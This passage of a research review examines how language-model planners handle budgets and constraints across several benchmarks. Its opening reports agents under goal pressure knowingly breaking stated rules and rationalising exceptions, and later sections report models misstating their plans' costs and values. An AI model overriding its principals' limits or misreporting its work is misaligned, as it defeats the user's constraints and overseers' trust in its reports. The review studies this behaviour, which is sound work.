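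The written reasoning is the best evidence that agents knowingly committed some of the violations. An agent that mentions the ban on flying and then argues for an exception hasn't forgotten the ban. But, as Jiang and Tang acknowledge, a model's explanation may not match what produced its decision. The low score for Qwen3-8B is also weaker evidence of forgetting than they suggest, because an average of 1.6 could come from many cases of forgetting, which score 2, or from a mix of firm refusals, which score 0, and open rationalisations, which score 5.

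GPT-4o failed 28.9% of the checks without much pressure and 45.5% under high pressure, so pressure isn't needed to explain most of its failures under high pressure. Jiang and Tang also tried having one model call summarise the situation, without the urgent language and raw error messages, before another call made the plan. This reduced Gemini's loss of adherence from 22.4 to 12.5 percentage points, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6. Something other than the urgent wording, such as the conflict between the goal and the rules, therefore probably caused most of GPT-4o's decline.

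The experiment is only indirect evidence about budgets. Budget limits were among the constraints, but the results aren't broken down by type, so they don't show how often a model knowingly overspent. The tasks were also designed so that the goal conflicted with the rules, and in some of them no plan could satisfy both. A planner has less reason to break the limit when it can stay within the budget and still return a decent plan. All five models have since been superseded.

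A follow-up paper from the same group, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, proposes a simple model of the trade. It gives each possible action a loss of

P × (probability of missing the goal) + λ × (1 if the action breaks a rule, 0 otherwise),

where P is the pressure, which rises as the remaining work grows relative to the remaining resources, and λ is the penalty for breaking a rule. If obeying the rule means certain failure and breaking it means certain success, the agent breaks the rule once P exceeds λ. If breaking the rule lowers the probability of failure by only half, P has to exceed 2λ. The agent in this model treats a hard limit as a soft one, much like the buyer who accepts an overrun because the penalty is small enough.

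The equation describes a possible mechanism. Jiang and colleagues present it as a conceptual abstraction and don't estimate P or λ from data. Their results table repeats the numbers from the earlier paper, so it doesn't confirm the effect a second time.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would give one model many small budget problems with known optimal plans, and change one feature at a time. It would also record every draft and require the model to state the cost of its final plan. These changes would be the most informative:

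| Change | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Ask for the best plan instead of any acceptable plan | More overruns if optimising harder is the cause |
| Add valuable plans that cost slightly more than the budget | More overruns if the model selects plans with underestimated costs |
| Display the exact cost of every draft | Far fewer overruns if cost errors are the cause |
| Repeat the budget just before the final answer | Fewer overruns if the model loses track of it |
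| Have a program submit the last draft that the model approved | Fewer overruns if corrections get lost |
| Make the goal urgent while displaying exact costs | More overruns if the model knowingly trades the budget for the goal |

Tempting plans should be tested both with and without exact costs displayed. Adding them could increase overruns because the model underestimates their costs or because it accepts breaking the limit to get a better plan. If the increase disappears when exact costs are displayed, the first explanation is right. If it remains even though the model states the costs correctly, the second is more likely. Expensive plans should replace unattractive ones so that the number and length of the options stay the same, since a longer prompt could itself make the model lose track of the budget.

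The experiment doesn't need to be very large if the effects are as big as in the four-item example. With 100 independent attempts per condition, the 95% interval is about 10–24% for an overrun rate of 16%, and about 1–7% for a rate of 2%.

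## Do feasibility and quality really conflict?

The argument that pushing for a better plan breaks the budget applies to one planner at a time. People who say that feasibility and quality conflict may mean only that, or they may mean something broader. There are three possible claims:

- A within-model trade-off: a model breaks the limit more often when its prompt pushes it towards a better plan.
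- A between-model pattern: models that find better plans also break the limit more often than other models do.
- An unavoidable limit: no planner can combine a high feasibility rate with plans close to the optimum.

The buyer with a budget of 100 and uncertain costs shows that the within-model trade-off can exist without the unavoidable limit.

| Standard deviation of cost errors | Planning limit | Feasibility rate | Average value of feasible plans |
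|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 84% | 107.0 |
| 5 | 95 | 98% | 102.1 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 98% | 107.0 |
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 114.0 |

When errors in the cost estimates have a standard deviation of 5, the buyer can make the plans less likely to exceed the budget only by accepting less value. Halving the errors makes the plans equally safe with no loss of value, and with exact costs the buyer always chooses the best feasible plan.

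### Participatory budgeting with three prompts

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on local projects and a planner funds a selection within a fixed budget. Damle and Faltings used 24 such votes, cast by people recruited online for an experiment. Each vote had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. They gave three open models two worked examples, followed by one of three prompts. In the greedy prompt, they told the model to rank projects by votes per dollar and fund them in that order. In the optimisation prompt, they described the task as a knapsack problem. In the hill-climbing prompt, they asked for five small sets of projects, chosen in different ways, and a final plan built from all of them.

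The results below are for models that saw the votes in structured form. Compliance means following the output format as well as staying within the budget, and a utility of 1 means the model did as well as a greedy program.

| Model | Greedy: compliance, utility | Optimisation: compliance, utility | Hill climbing: compliance, utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86, 0.59 | 0.78, 0.90 | 0.79, 0.88 |
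| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 0.69, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.72 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, Nvidia's version | 0.89, 0.55 | 0.96, 0.51 | 0.97, 0.76 |

Qwen2.5-72B's results fit a trade-off between compliance and utility within a single model. When the prompt changed from greedy to optimisation, its utility rose to one and a half times the earlier level, but its compliance fell by 0.08. The same change improved LLaMA-3.1-70B on both measures. Nvidia's version of LLaMA-3.1-70B gained compliance and lost a little utility under the optimisation prompt, then did better on both under the hill-climbing prompt.

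Damle and Faltings also tested the models with the votes rewritten as prose, and with the votes removed, so that the model had to guess preferences from the voters' age, sex and education. The three formats and three models give 18 comparisons between the greedy prompt and one of the other two prompts. Utility rose in 17 of them, while compliance rose in nine and fell in nine. The trade-off therefore isn't general, though it may be real for Qwen2.5-72B, which lost compliance in five of its six comparisons.

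Even for Qwen2.5-72B, the evidence is weak. The fall from 0.86 to 0.78 amounts to about two of the 24 problems, and formatting errors could explain some of it. All three prompts also have the same goal, the highest utility within a strict budget, and the steps in the optimisation prompt are almost the same as those in the greedy one. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, compliance improved by 0.06, which is much less than the standard deviation of 0.20 between its runs with the greedy prompt.

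An answer from LLaMA-3.1-70B shows why labels such as "bold" and "cautious" can mislead. The model listed five projects that together cost about $816,000, against a budget of $500,000. In its written reasoning, it found the total too high and kept only three projects, which would have cost about $446,000, but its final list still had all five. Damle and Faltings count this as a failure because a city would act on the list, not the reasoning. The printed answer puts the list before the reasoning, although the prompt asked for the opposite order. If the model wrote the list first, the correction came too late, because a model can't change what it has already written.

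In the other answer, the model chose six projects for $137,000 and then stopped, writing that the next project would exceed the $500,000 budget, although $363,000 remained. A greedy program spent $481,400 on the same problem. Both answers came from the greedy prompt, so the same model with the same instructions overspent one budget by about $316,000 and left most of another unused. A planner that stops this early can add a lot of value before it reaches the budget limit, which helps explain how utility could rise without compliance falling.

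The study also gives some evidence against the between-model pattern. When Damle and Faltings added conflicts between projects, Qwen2.5-72B had the highest compliance and the highest utility, with and without the votes. Among much smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B had an average compliance of 0.64 and a utility of 0.61, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 for LLaMA-3.2-3B.

An earlier test of planning puzzles had a similar result. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on tasks in which robots carry objects between rooms. GPT-4 produced a feasible plan 70% of the time and an optimal one 20% of the time. The newer o1-mini scored 80% on both measures, and o1-preview scored 90% on feasibility and 70% on optimality, so both beat GPT-4 on both measures. The apparent trade-off between o1-mini and o1-preview is a difference of about one task on each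 measure.

### Six models on ConstraintBench

*ConstraintBench* compares more models on a wider range of problems. Tso and colleagues used 200 tasks, 20 from each of ten business domains. In February 2026, six models answered each task once, without a solver. The quality column gives the average share of the optimal objective that each model's feasible plans achieved.

| Model | Feasible | Quality of feasible plans | Feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum |
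|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 95.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 93.8% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 94.0% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 89.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 96.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 94.8% | 8.5% |

The correlation between feasibility and quality across the six models is about 0.1, compared with −0.6 for the bold and cautious models in city sensing. It rises to about 0.6 if quality is measured as the share of a model's feasible plans within 0.1% of the optimum. Neither 0.1 nor 0.6 is reliable, because there are only six models and each model's quality score covers a different set of solved tasks. Still, better optimisers don't appear to break more constraints here.

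GPT-5.2-pro is a version of GPT-5.2 that uses more computation for each answer, so comparing the two is a rough test of what extra computation does. Their feasibility rates are almost the same, but GPT-5.2-pro found many more near-optimal plans. In bin packing and job-shop scheduling, it produced more feasible plans and more near-optimal ones. In order fulfilment, feasible plans fell from 16 to 14 out of 20 while near-optimal ones rose from three to five. That does look like a trade-off, but the differences are very small.

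Claude Opus 4.6 also produced better plans than Opus 4.5 but had a slightly lower feasibility rate, because it returned fewer readable answers. It failed to return one on 13 tasks, while Opus 4.5 failed on five. Among the readable answers, 52.4% of Opus 4.6's plans were feasible, compared with 51.8% of Opus 4.5's. Most such failures in the study happened because a model used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never wrote the plan. Longer reasoning can therefore lower the feasibility rate even if it doesn't make the model more likely to exceed the budget.

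Tso and colleagues conclude that feasibility is the main bottleneck, because the models' feasible plans were on average within 4–11% of the optimum. This conclusion depends on how good a plan has to be. Averaged over the six models, 46% of the answers were infeasible, and another 37% were feasible but more than 0.1% from the optimum. With a threshold of 5%, the 37% falls to 16%. Feasibility is clearly the larger problem for a user who would accept a plan within 5% of the optimum, but less clearly so for one who needs the optimum itself. *OPT-Engine* (2026), another benchmark, supports their view. In its tests, adding even simple constraints to familiar problems greatly reduced the models' accuracy, while changing the objective had little effect.

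### How the infeasible plans failed

If pursuing better plans caused most of the failures, most of the violations should improve the objective. Tso and colleagues sorted all 4,314 violations in the 1,200 answers into categories.

| Kind of failure | Main domains | Violations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood structure | Project planning, crew assignment | 2,758 | Scheduling less time for a task than it needs |
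| Invented items | Bin packing | 691 | Using a bin that doesn't exist |
| Particular rules missed | Vehicle routing, portfolios, shift scheduling | 615 | Ignoring delivery times |
| Budget or capacity limits | Facility location, order fulfilment | 105 | Opening too many facilities |
| Other | Various | 145 | |

Budget and capacity limits account for only 2.4% of the violations. They could account for a larger share of failed plans, because one misunderstood schedule can break many constraints at once. But many of the other errors have no obvious connection with trying to produce a better plan. For example, referring to a bin by the wrong name makes a plan unusable without improving its quality.

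Some violations do fit the idea that feasibility and quality conflict. In the portfolio tasks, models chose assets with high expected returns but missed requirements such as keeping at least 25% of the money in a defensive group. In project planning, where the aim is to finish as early as possible, scheduling too little time for a task also makes the plan look better. Tso and colleagues attribute these scheduling errors to a misreading of the duration rules, which is plausible because the errors occurred in all the models and nearly all the tasks. A test that changed the objective but kept the rules could help show whether the models misread the rules or broke them in pursuit of the objective.

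In facility location, where the aim is the lowest total cost, 85% of the plans were feasible, but none was within 0.1% of the optimum. The closest cost 0.8% more than the optimum. The models probably used sensible rules of thumb, such as opening cheap facilities and assigning customers to nearby ones. Such rules can satisfy the constraints without finding the cheapest combination.

Most violations in this domain were small budget overruns, which happened because the models opened slightly too many facilities. The extra spending probably didn't improve the plans. In a sample task, opening one car-parts centre costs $42,000, while supplying customers from it costs $3.60 per unit, or $1,800 at its full capacity of 500 units. With costs like these, an unnecessary centre could hardly save enough on supply to cover the cost of opening it. Closing it would bring the plan closer to both the budget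 and the optimum.

The direction of the objective therefore matters. When the objective is to minimise cost, rather than maximise value as in the four-item example, improving a plan often also brings it closer to fitting the budget. Feasibility and quality can still conflict when the budget applies to only part of the cost. For example, a facility might save more in supply costs than it costs to open, yet push total opening costs over their limit.

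The models also misreported the objective values of their own plans. Depending on the model, the reported value was wrong on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks, and the median size of these errors ranged from 3.8% to 20.9%. GPT-5.2-pro once reported 2.3 times the true value for a correct assignment, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview reported a return of 105.7 instead of 0.1057. These errors can't explain most of the missed optima, since at least 83% of the values were not flagged as wrong. But a model that uses its own figures to choose between two drafts will sometimes keep the worse one.

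### Power grids, where a planner can't play safe

Leaving a safety margin can help a planner stay within a budget, but it can't help with a rule that two quantities must be equal. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on a problem with both kinds of constraint. The models had to set generator outputs and voltages in an electricity grid to meet demand at the lowest cost. Each output and voltage had to stay within an allowed range, and the power at every junction had to balance within a small tolerance.

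Before extra training, the models met the generator and voltage limits at least 98% of the time on grids with 14 and 30 junctions. But on average, only 0.1% to 11.7% of junctions balanced, depending on the model and grid. The micro rate across all checks was about 55–60%, but the feasibility rate can't exceed the average share of junctions that balance, and was probably close to zero.

Bernier and colleagues measured quality by how close a model's numbers were to a solver's. Fine-tuning on solved examples brought the numbers closer and usually made more answers readable. It barely changed the overall satisfaction rate, though, so a plan can be numerically close to the best one and still be unusable.

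One result in the study resembles a trade-off within a model. Adding worked examples to the fine-tuned models' prompts brought their answers closer to the solver's in all six comparisons on the two smaller grids, but the share of satisfied checks fell by 1 to 7 percentage points in five of the six. However, the scores leave out unreadable answers, and for one model the share of readable answers rose from about a third to almost all. The scores with and without examples therefore cover different sets of answers, and the change could be a selection effect.

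The most useful result comes from training some of the models with rewards for a readable format and for satisfying constraints. One model's share of balanced junctions rose from 10.6% to 24.6% on the 30-junction grid but fell from 3.9% to 1.4% on the 14-junction one. The reward gave no credit for a low cost, so it didn't encourage the models to sacrifice feasibility for quality, yet feasibility remained poor. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. Still, the result shows that a low feasibility rate isn't enough to establish a trade-off.

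### Planners that do well on both

If a planner reliably produces feasible, near-optimal plans for a set of problems, then feasibility and quality do not inevitably conflict on those problems. Gurobi already produces such plans for every task in *ConstraintBench*, although *ConstraintBench* selected its tasks partly because Gurobi could do so.

Language models that can run code now come close to the best existing methods on some hard problems. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a description of a type of problem, a Python environment and a single prompt. One task was to write an algorithm for choosing which products a shop should offer when customers differ in their tastes. On all 1,794 test problems with additional linear constraints, the algorithm's revenue was at most 0.1% below the best result from an earlier study's methods, which included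 an exact solver and a neural network with local search. Older models in Baek's study did much worse on some of the other problems, so a trade-off between feasibility and quality measured on one generation of models may not apply to the next.

Changing how a model states the problem can also improve both feasibility and quality. In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, Qwen3.5-27B produced feasible schedules 23.7% of the time when it wrote them directly, with a median gap of 395.8%. When it used a small formal language for scheduling, 55.3% of its schedules were feasible and the median gap was 0.0%. The two medians may cover different tasks, but the additional tasks it solved were probably not the easiest, so the difference in tasks is unlikely to explain such a large improvement in the gap.

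Training can have the same effect on a model that writes its plans directly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to return 20 plans representing the best compromises between two competing objectives. Its plans were almost always feasible and achieved 95–98% of a solver's score for how well such a set covers the possible compromises. Beyond a certain point, improving one objective makes the other worse, but the best compromises are all feasible by definition, so feasibility doesn't prevent a plan from being among the best. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026) adds a repair step and reports that all the resulting plans were feasible on seven types of problem, with competitive optimality gaps.

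Sometimes the difference between an infeasible plan and a good feasible one is tiny. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* gives two examples in which a model had to divide 60 units of power among 150 channels. The allocation from o4-mini added up to 60.4482 and the one from Gemini 3 Flash to 60.0105. In this problem, the objective f is zero when there is no power, and each extra unit adds less than the one before, so

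f(cx) ≥ c × f(x) for any c between 0 and 1.

Multiplying every number in o4-mini's plan by 60/60.4482 would make it feasible and keep at least 99.2% of its value. The buyer with four indivisible items can't make such a small adjustment. But even a larger loss wouldn't show that feasibility and quality must conflict, because the extra value in the infeasible plan was never available within the budget.

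If a program can check each draft exactly, a planner can search longer without sacrificing feasibility, as long as it keeps the best feasible draft it has found. But sometimes any feasible plan is hard to find. In the crew-assignment tasks of *ConstraintBench*, the models found only one feasible plan in 120 attempts. In such cases, time spent improving a plan can leave less time to find a feasible one, though a faster planner would do better at both.

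Feasibility and quality do conflict when nobody can know the true cost before committing to a plan. A city that approves a building project, for example, may not learn its final cost for years. Any planner, including a conventional solver, must then either accept some risk of an overrun or choose a plan that leaves some of the budget unspent.

### The claim that survives

Only the within-model trade-off works as a general explanation, and only when the objective rewards spending and the planner makes errors in estimating costs. The planner must also be using its existing abilities well, because one that leaves $363,000 unspent by mistake can improve its plan with no extra risk. Qwen2.5-72B's results are consistent with this trade-off, but no experiment here changed only how hard a model was told to optimise. The between-model pattern appears in the city-sensing results but not in *ConstraintBench*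 or the participatory-budgeting study, so it isn't a safe basis for choosing a model.

A user can look for the trade-off by running the same model on the same tasks with several prompts. If one prompt gives both a higher feasibility rate and better feasible plans, that prompt is the better choice. Otherwise, the choice depends on how serious a violation would be, as it does when choosing between two planners.

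## Tight budgets, and budgets spent while the agent works

How often a planner overspends depends partly on how tight the budget is. In the four-item example, thirteen of the sixteen possible plans cost 100 or less, so picking a plan at random would give a feasibility rate of 81%. With a budget of 50, only six plans would fit, and the rate would fall to 38%. A feasibility rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how tight the budget was.

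### Measuring tightness

When a task has a fixed goal, such as reaching a city or rebuilding a stack of blocks, tightness can be measured by

budget ratio = B / c_min

where c_min is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal and satisfies every other constraint. Below 1, no plan is feasible. At exactly 1, only the cheapest plans fit, and the budget gets looser as the ratio rises.

This ratio doesn't work for the four-item example, because the cheapest plan there is to buy nothing, which costs 0. A better ratio divides the budget by the cost of the plan the buyer would choose without a budget limit. In the example, that plan is to buy everything for 135, so a budget of 100 gives a ratio of 0.74. Once the ratio reaches 1, the budget no longer restricts the buyer's choice.

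When the aim is to minimize cost and the budget equals the lowest possible cost (a budget ratio of 1), every feasible plan is also optimal. Tests of cost-optimal planning therefore also show how models would do under the tightest possible budget. On the hardest tasks in *CostBench* (Liu, 2026), GPT-5 matched the cheapest plan less than 75% of the time, even when nothing changed during the work. Under that budget, it would have overspent or failed on roughly a quarter of these tasks or more.

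When a planner ignores the budget, its feasibility rate at a limit B is the share of its plans that are otherwise valid and cost no more than B. If it produces the two block plans mentioned earlier, costing 11 and 14, equally often, its rate is 50% for budgets from 11 to just under 14 and 100% from 14 upwards, even though its plans never change. To test whether a model responds to a budget, a researcher can run it without one, calculate this rate for each limit, and compare the results with the model's rates when it is told the limit.

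### Comparing tight and loose budgets

Zhang and Liu (first version dated 20 May 2025) tested language models under tight and looser budgets. Testing the same model at more than one budget helps show how its plans fail.

Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time when the budget equals the optimal cost and 50% of the time when the budget is slightly higher. If it wrote the same plans under both budgets, 10% of its plans were optimal, 40% were valid but cost slightly too much, and the other 50% were invalid or exceeded even the higher budget. This breakdown would be only a guess, because a model that knows the limit may plan differently, but either success rate alone would still be misleading.

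Zhang and Liu's method, CATS, combines a language model with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial plans and concentrates on the promising ones. The search accounts for the cost of each action. Tight limits lead it to recognise quickly that a budget can't be met, while looser ones leave it room to look for the cheapest plan. Zhang and Liu report that models such as GPT-4.1 often struggle under tight budgets when used alone, while CATS succeeds more often and finds cheaper plans. This is expected if the models' main difficulty is finding the cheapest sequence of actions, since a search can discard expensive drafts without spending any of the budget.

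### Paying for each attempt

An agent that pays for its tools spends part of its budget whenever it tries a plan, and it can't know in advance what the plan will cost, because a tool may fail and need another call.

Liu and colleagues built a test of this kind from 765 existing tool-use tasks. For each task, they offered the agent 20 relevant tools, drew the price per call at random between 5 and 50, and set the budget at 50. A call costs 27.5 on average, so an agent that ignores prices can afford about two. Their published rates imply that only about 82% of the tasks can be solved within the budget.

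Their method, INTENT, checks each tool call before the agent makes it:

1. A language model trained on records of past tool calls simulates the rest of the task, assuming that every call gives the agent what it wants. This reveals which tools the agent currently plans to use.
2. A second trained model estimates the probability ρ that each of those calls will really succeed.
3. INTENT divides each price c by ρ. If the agent repeats a call until it works and the chance of success stays the same, it needs 1/ρ attempts on average, at an expected cost of c/ρ.
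4. INTENT allows the call if the agent can afford it now and γ × Σ(c/ρ) is no more than the remaining budget. Otherwise it shows the agent the forecast, and the agent replans.

A higher value of the parameter γ makes INTENT more cautious about risk. Suppose an agent has 50 units left and plans to look up a company filing and then buy market data. Each attempt at the lookup costs 12 units and has a 60% chance of success, and each attempt at the purchase costs 24 and has an 80% chance. The plan costs 36 units if both steps work the first time, but its expected cost, including retries, is 12/0.6 + 24/0.8 = 50. INTENT would allow the plan at γ = 1 and reject it at γ = 1.2.

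An expected cost within the budget doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish. In this example, the budget is enough only if the market data arrives on the first attempt and the filing within two attempts, which happens 0.8 × 0.84, or about 67%, of the time. Otherwise the agent runs out of money before it has both. It still can't overspend, because INTENT blocks any call that costs more than the remaining balance. The forecast's purpose is to help the agent finish within that limit.

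The table compares INTENT with simpler methods. "Solved" means that a language model acting as judge accepted the result.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget, solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget, solved |
|---|---|---|
| No information about costs | 34.5%, 19.1% | 24.7%, 18.1% |
| Told the prices and its spending so far | 67.2%, 30.9% | 87.6%, 48.5% |
| Blocked, with a search that drops over-budget branches | 100%, 44.9% | 100%, 57.2% |
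| Blocked, with a fixed quota of calls per tool | 100%, 46.4% | 100%, 57.7% |
| Blocked, with a budget tracker | 100%, 53.0% | 100%, 52.8% |
| Blocked, with one simulated future | 100%, 58.9% | 100%, 71.4% |
| INTENT | 100%, 63.8% | 100%, 76.0% |

Telling GPT-4.1 mini what it was spending nearly doubled its feasibility rate, but the model still went over budget on 32.8% of the tasks, even though its average spending, 43.4, was below the limit. It cut costs mostly by making fewer calls. Dividing average spending by average price per call gives roughly 3.6 calls per task without cost information and 1.8 with it, while the average price fell only from 28.2 to 24.2.

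GPT-5 nano overspent on only 12.4% of the tasks when told its spending. It solved more tasks than GPT-4.1 mini and stayed within budget more often. With INTENT, it solved far more tasks while its average spending fell from 38.1 units to 29.2. Its difficulty seems to have been choosing the right calls, more than spending too little. These figures from Liu and colleagues don't fit well with their description of reasoning models like GPT-5 nano as complying only by becoming too conservative.

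With GPT-5 nano, the forecasts did more than prevent overruns. The prompted agent would have solved 60.9% of the tasks if all its overruns had been successes, but INTENT solved 76.0%. At least 15 percentage points of the improvement therefore came from tasks that the prompted agent had failed while staying within budget. With GPT-4.1 mini, the same calculation gives 63.7%, almost exactly INTENT's score, so preventing overruns could account for all of the improvement.

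These results probably overstate how well a thrifty agent would do in practice. Prices in the test were random, so a cheap tool was as likely to be good as an expensive one, whereas in a real market the best data often costs more. INTENT also used 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tokens as the agent without cost information, and none of them counted against the budget. The extra tokens are worthwhile when they are cheap relative to the tools.

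### Limits an agent can exceed, and limits it can't

Every blocked method in the table has a feasibility rate of 100% because the software refuses to let the agent overspend. That rate says nothing about the agent. Enforcing a limit changes the form that bad planning takes, and the details of enforcement matter:

| Kind of limit | What happens when the agent reaches it | How a badly planned task fails |
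|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt only | The agent can keep spending | Overrun |
| Software blocks further paid actions | The agent can still submit what it has | Unfinished or poorly supported answer |
| Software cuts off the output | The text stops wherever it is | Answer missing altogether |
| Each subtask has its own limit | One subtask stops, though money remains | That subtask is lost |

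The right measure for an enforced limit is the share of tasks the agent completes well, and for an unenforced one it is the feasibility rate together with the quality of what the agent delivered. Comparing one system's completion rate under an enforced limit with another's feasibility rate under an unenforced one would be meaningless. The "solved" figures in the table allow a fair comparison in both cases because they count tasks completed within budget.

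Even when software enforces the budget, an agent needs to plan ahead, because blocking a purchase can't recover money already spent. If the agent books a non-refundable hotel and the software then blocks the flight for exceeding the budget, the traveller stays within budget but loses the price of the hotel.

Search methods have the same weakness with tokens. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* points out that most of them use the budget only to decide when to stop. As a result, they may still be starting new lines of reasoning when the tokens run out, or may stop before finishing a promising one. The paper's method explores broadly at first, then concentrates on completing answers as the remaining budget shrinks.

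### Six problems and one budget

When several tasks share one enforced budget, a model must also decide how to divide it among them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *R³-Bench* with sets of six problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Each set had three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order and without difficulty labels. In one setting, the models wrote their answers under a token limit. In the other, they worked as agents with a limited number of computing actions and saw how many remained.

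Each model's budget was set at 20% or 80% of what it had used without a limit, so tightness is relative to the model's own usage. By the same measure, the budget of 50 in the INTENT test was tighter for GPT-5 nano (34% of its usual spending) than for GPT-4.1 mini (49%).

A relative budget puts similar pressure on every model, but it gives more tokens to wasteful ones. GPT-5.5 naturally wrote so little that at the 20% level, its budget for abstract reasoning, divided equally among the problems, came to six tokens each. Its low scores without tools at that level reflect an almost impossible limit and don't show how it would compare with other models given the same number of tokens.

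To find out how much better each model could have done, Wang and colleagues ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times each. They used the results to calculate which division of the shared budget would give the most correct answers. The table shows their agent results averaged over the three subjects, with the score that division would give after each actual score.

| Model | 20% budget: solved, calculated best | 80% budget: solved, calculated best |
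|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4.01, 4.35 | 4.83, 5.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.81, 5.08 | 4.23, 5.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.49, 3.97 | 4.83, 5.15 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.43, 4.33 | 4.09, 5.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.45, 3.96 | 4.64, 5.36 |
| Hy-3 | 1.34, 3.17 | 1.25, 4.01 |

The calculated score was higher than the actual one in 71 of 72 comparisons across all models, subjects and settings, and equal in the remaining one. Some of this gap was unavoidable, because the calculation uses the difficulty of each problem from the start. It also selects the allocation that did best in a small number of runs, so it tends to favour problems on which the model was lucky, an example of the optimiser's curse. Neither point explains why Hy-3 solved fewer problems when it had four times as many actions.

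The reasons for failure changed with the budget pressure. Among problems that the calculated allocation included but the agent missed, the most common cause at the 20% level for four of the six models was that the agent had used the budget on other problems. This accounted for 42% to 95% of their misses. At the 80% level, the most common cause for four models was stopping after partial progress, which accounted for 38% to 67%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the clearest case of this under-investment. It abandoned problems it had solved when given them individually, even though the same budget could have been divided to cover them.

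A model writing answers without tools also tends to use up its token budget in the order the problems appear. Under strong pressure, the first of six problems took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the tokens, compared with 16.7% in an even split. Accuracy was lower on the sixth problem than on the first for every model at both budget levels. Prompt length explains little of this difference. When two of the models were given all six problems but asked to answer only one, accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points on average.

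Wang and colleagues also argue that some models would have done better by dividing the tokens equally. At the 80% level, without tools, they report this result for three of the six models in the abstract but for four in the results section. The comparison favors equal division because they count a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within a sixth of the budget. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but it gets only one attempt in the shared test.

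Requiring agents to try every problem once before using a second action on any of them had mixed results. The rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score at the 20% level from 2.60 to 4.10, but it lowered Hy-3's score in abstract reasoning from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that running a program gives useful early evidence about whether a problem is worth more effort, while a brief look at a reasoning puzzle gives much less.

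### Predicting the cost of unfinished work

An agent would divide a budget better if it could tell how much more a task will need. In June 2026, Lin and colleagues tested whether five models could estimate this. They let the models finish tasks without telling them to economise, then replayed each record up to a given step. At each step, they asked the same model either to give a range for its remaining consumption or to say that it could no longer finish within the limit.

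They score each range on whether it contains the true figure and on how narrow it is:

score = 1 − (upper end − lower end) / true remaining cost

with a score of 0 if the range misses the truth or the formula gives a negative number. If an agent really needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. A range of 500 to 1,500 is correct but scores 0, because it is too wide to be of much use.

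The ranges usually missed the true figure. On software repair tasks, the share that contained it varied from 6.5% for Qwen3-235B to 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant. The highest share in any of the four test environments was 50.2%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro managing a simulated warehouse under limits on money, time and storage space. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the estimates were too low more often than too high.

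An agent that underestimates its remaining costs will start work it can't afford to finish, so its safety margin must include the average underestimate. Projecting past spending forward may give a better estimate. If an agent has spent $300 in three of twelve equal periods, this method predicts another $900. In the warehouse, it was often as accurate as the models' own forecasts of monetary cost. The models did better at predicting storage use, especially early on.

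Agents were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run as soon as the model predicted that success was impossible would still have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most tokens but gave the most false alarms.

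Skill at the task and skill at forecasting were only weakly related, with a correlation of about 0.35. Training improved predictions of success or failure much more than predictions of budget use. On a box-pushing puzzle, it raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%, but even after further training, only 47% of the model's predicted ranges for budget use contained the true value. Trained models kept only 17–36% of their score when moved to a different kind of task, so an agent's forecasts should be tested on the work it will do.

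Lin and colleagues replayed finished runs, so they measured what a model can predict but not whether it would act on its predictions. An agent may predict that it will fail a task and still keep working on it.

### Choosing tasks and setting its own limits

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) made models act on their forecasts. Each model received 30 problems and, in the main test, half the tokens it had needed to attempt them all. Before starting, it had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to assign to each. It received no feedback for revising the plan.

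They then carried out each plan in two ways. In the advisory version, only the total budget was enforced, and the model could use more or less than it had assigned to a problem. In the binding version, the software stopped each problem at its assigned limit and deducted the whole assignment even if the model finished early. The score is

η = (problems solved − random planner's average) / (best possible − random planner's average)

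so a model that solves 9 problems when a random planner solves 6 and a perfect one solves 12 has a score of 0.5. A negative score is worse than random.

No model did well across all four subjects with advisory limits, and most had negative scores once their own limits became binding. Of the 30 configurations tested, only Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning had a positive score in every subject under binding limits. Extended reasoning usually made models better at solving problems but not at choosing them. It also made results under binding limits worse, because longer reasoning was more likely to run past the limit.

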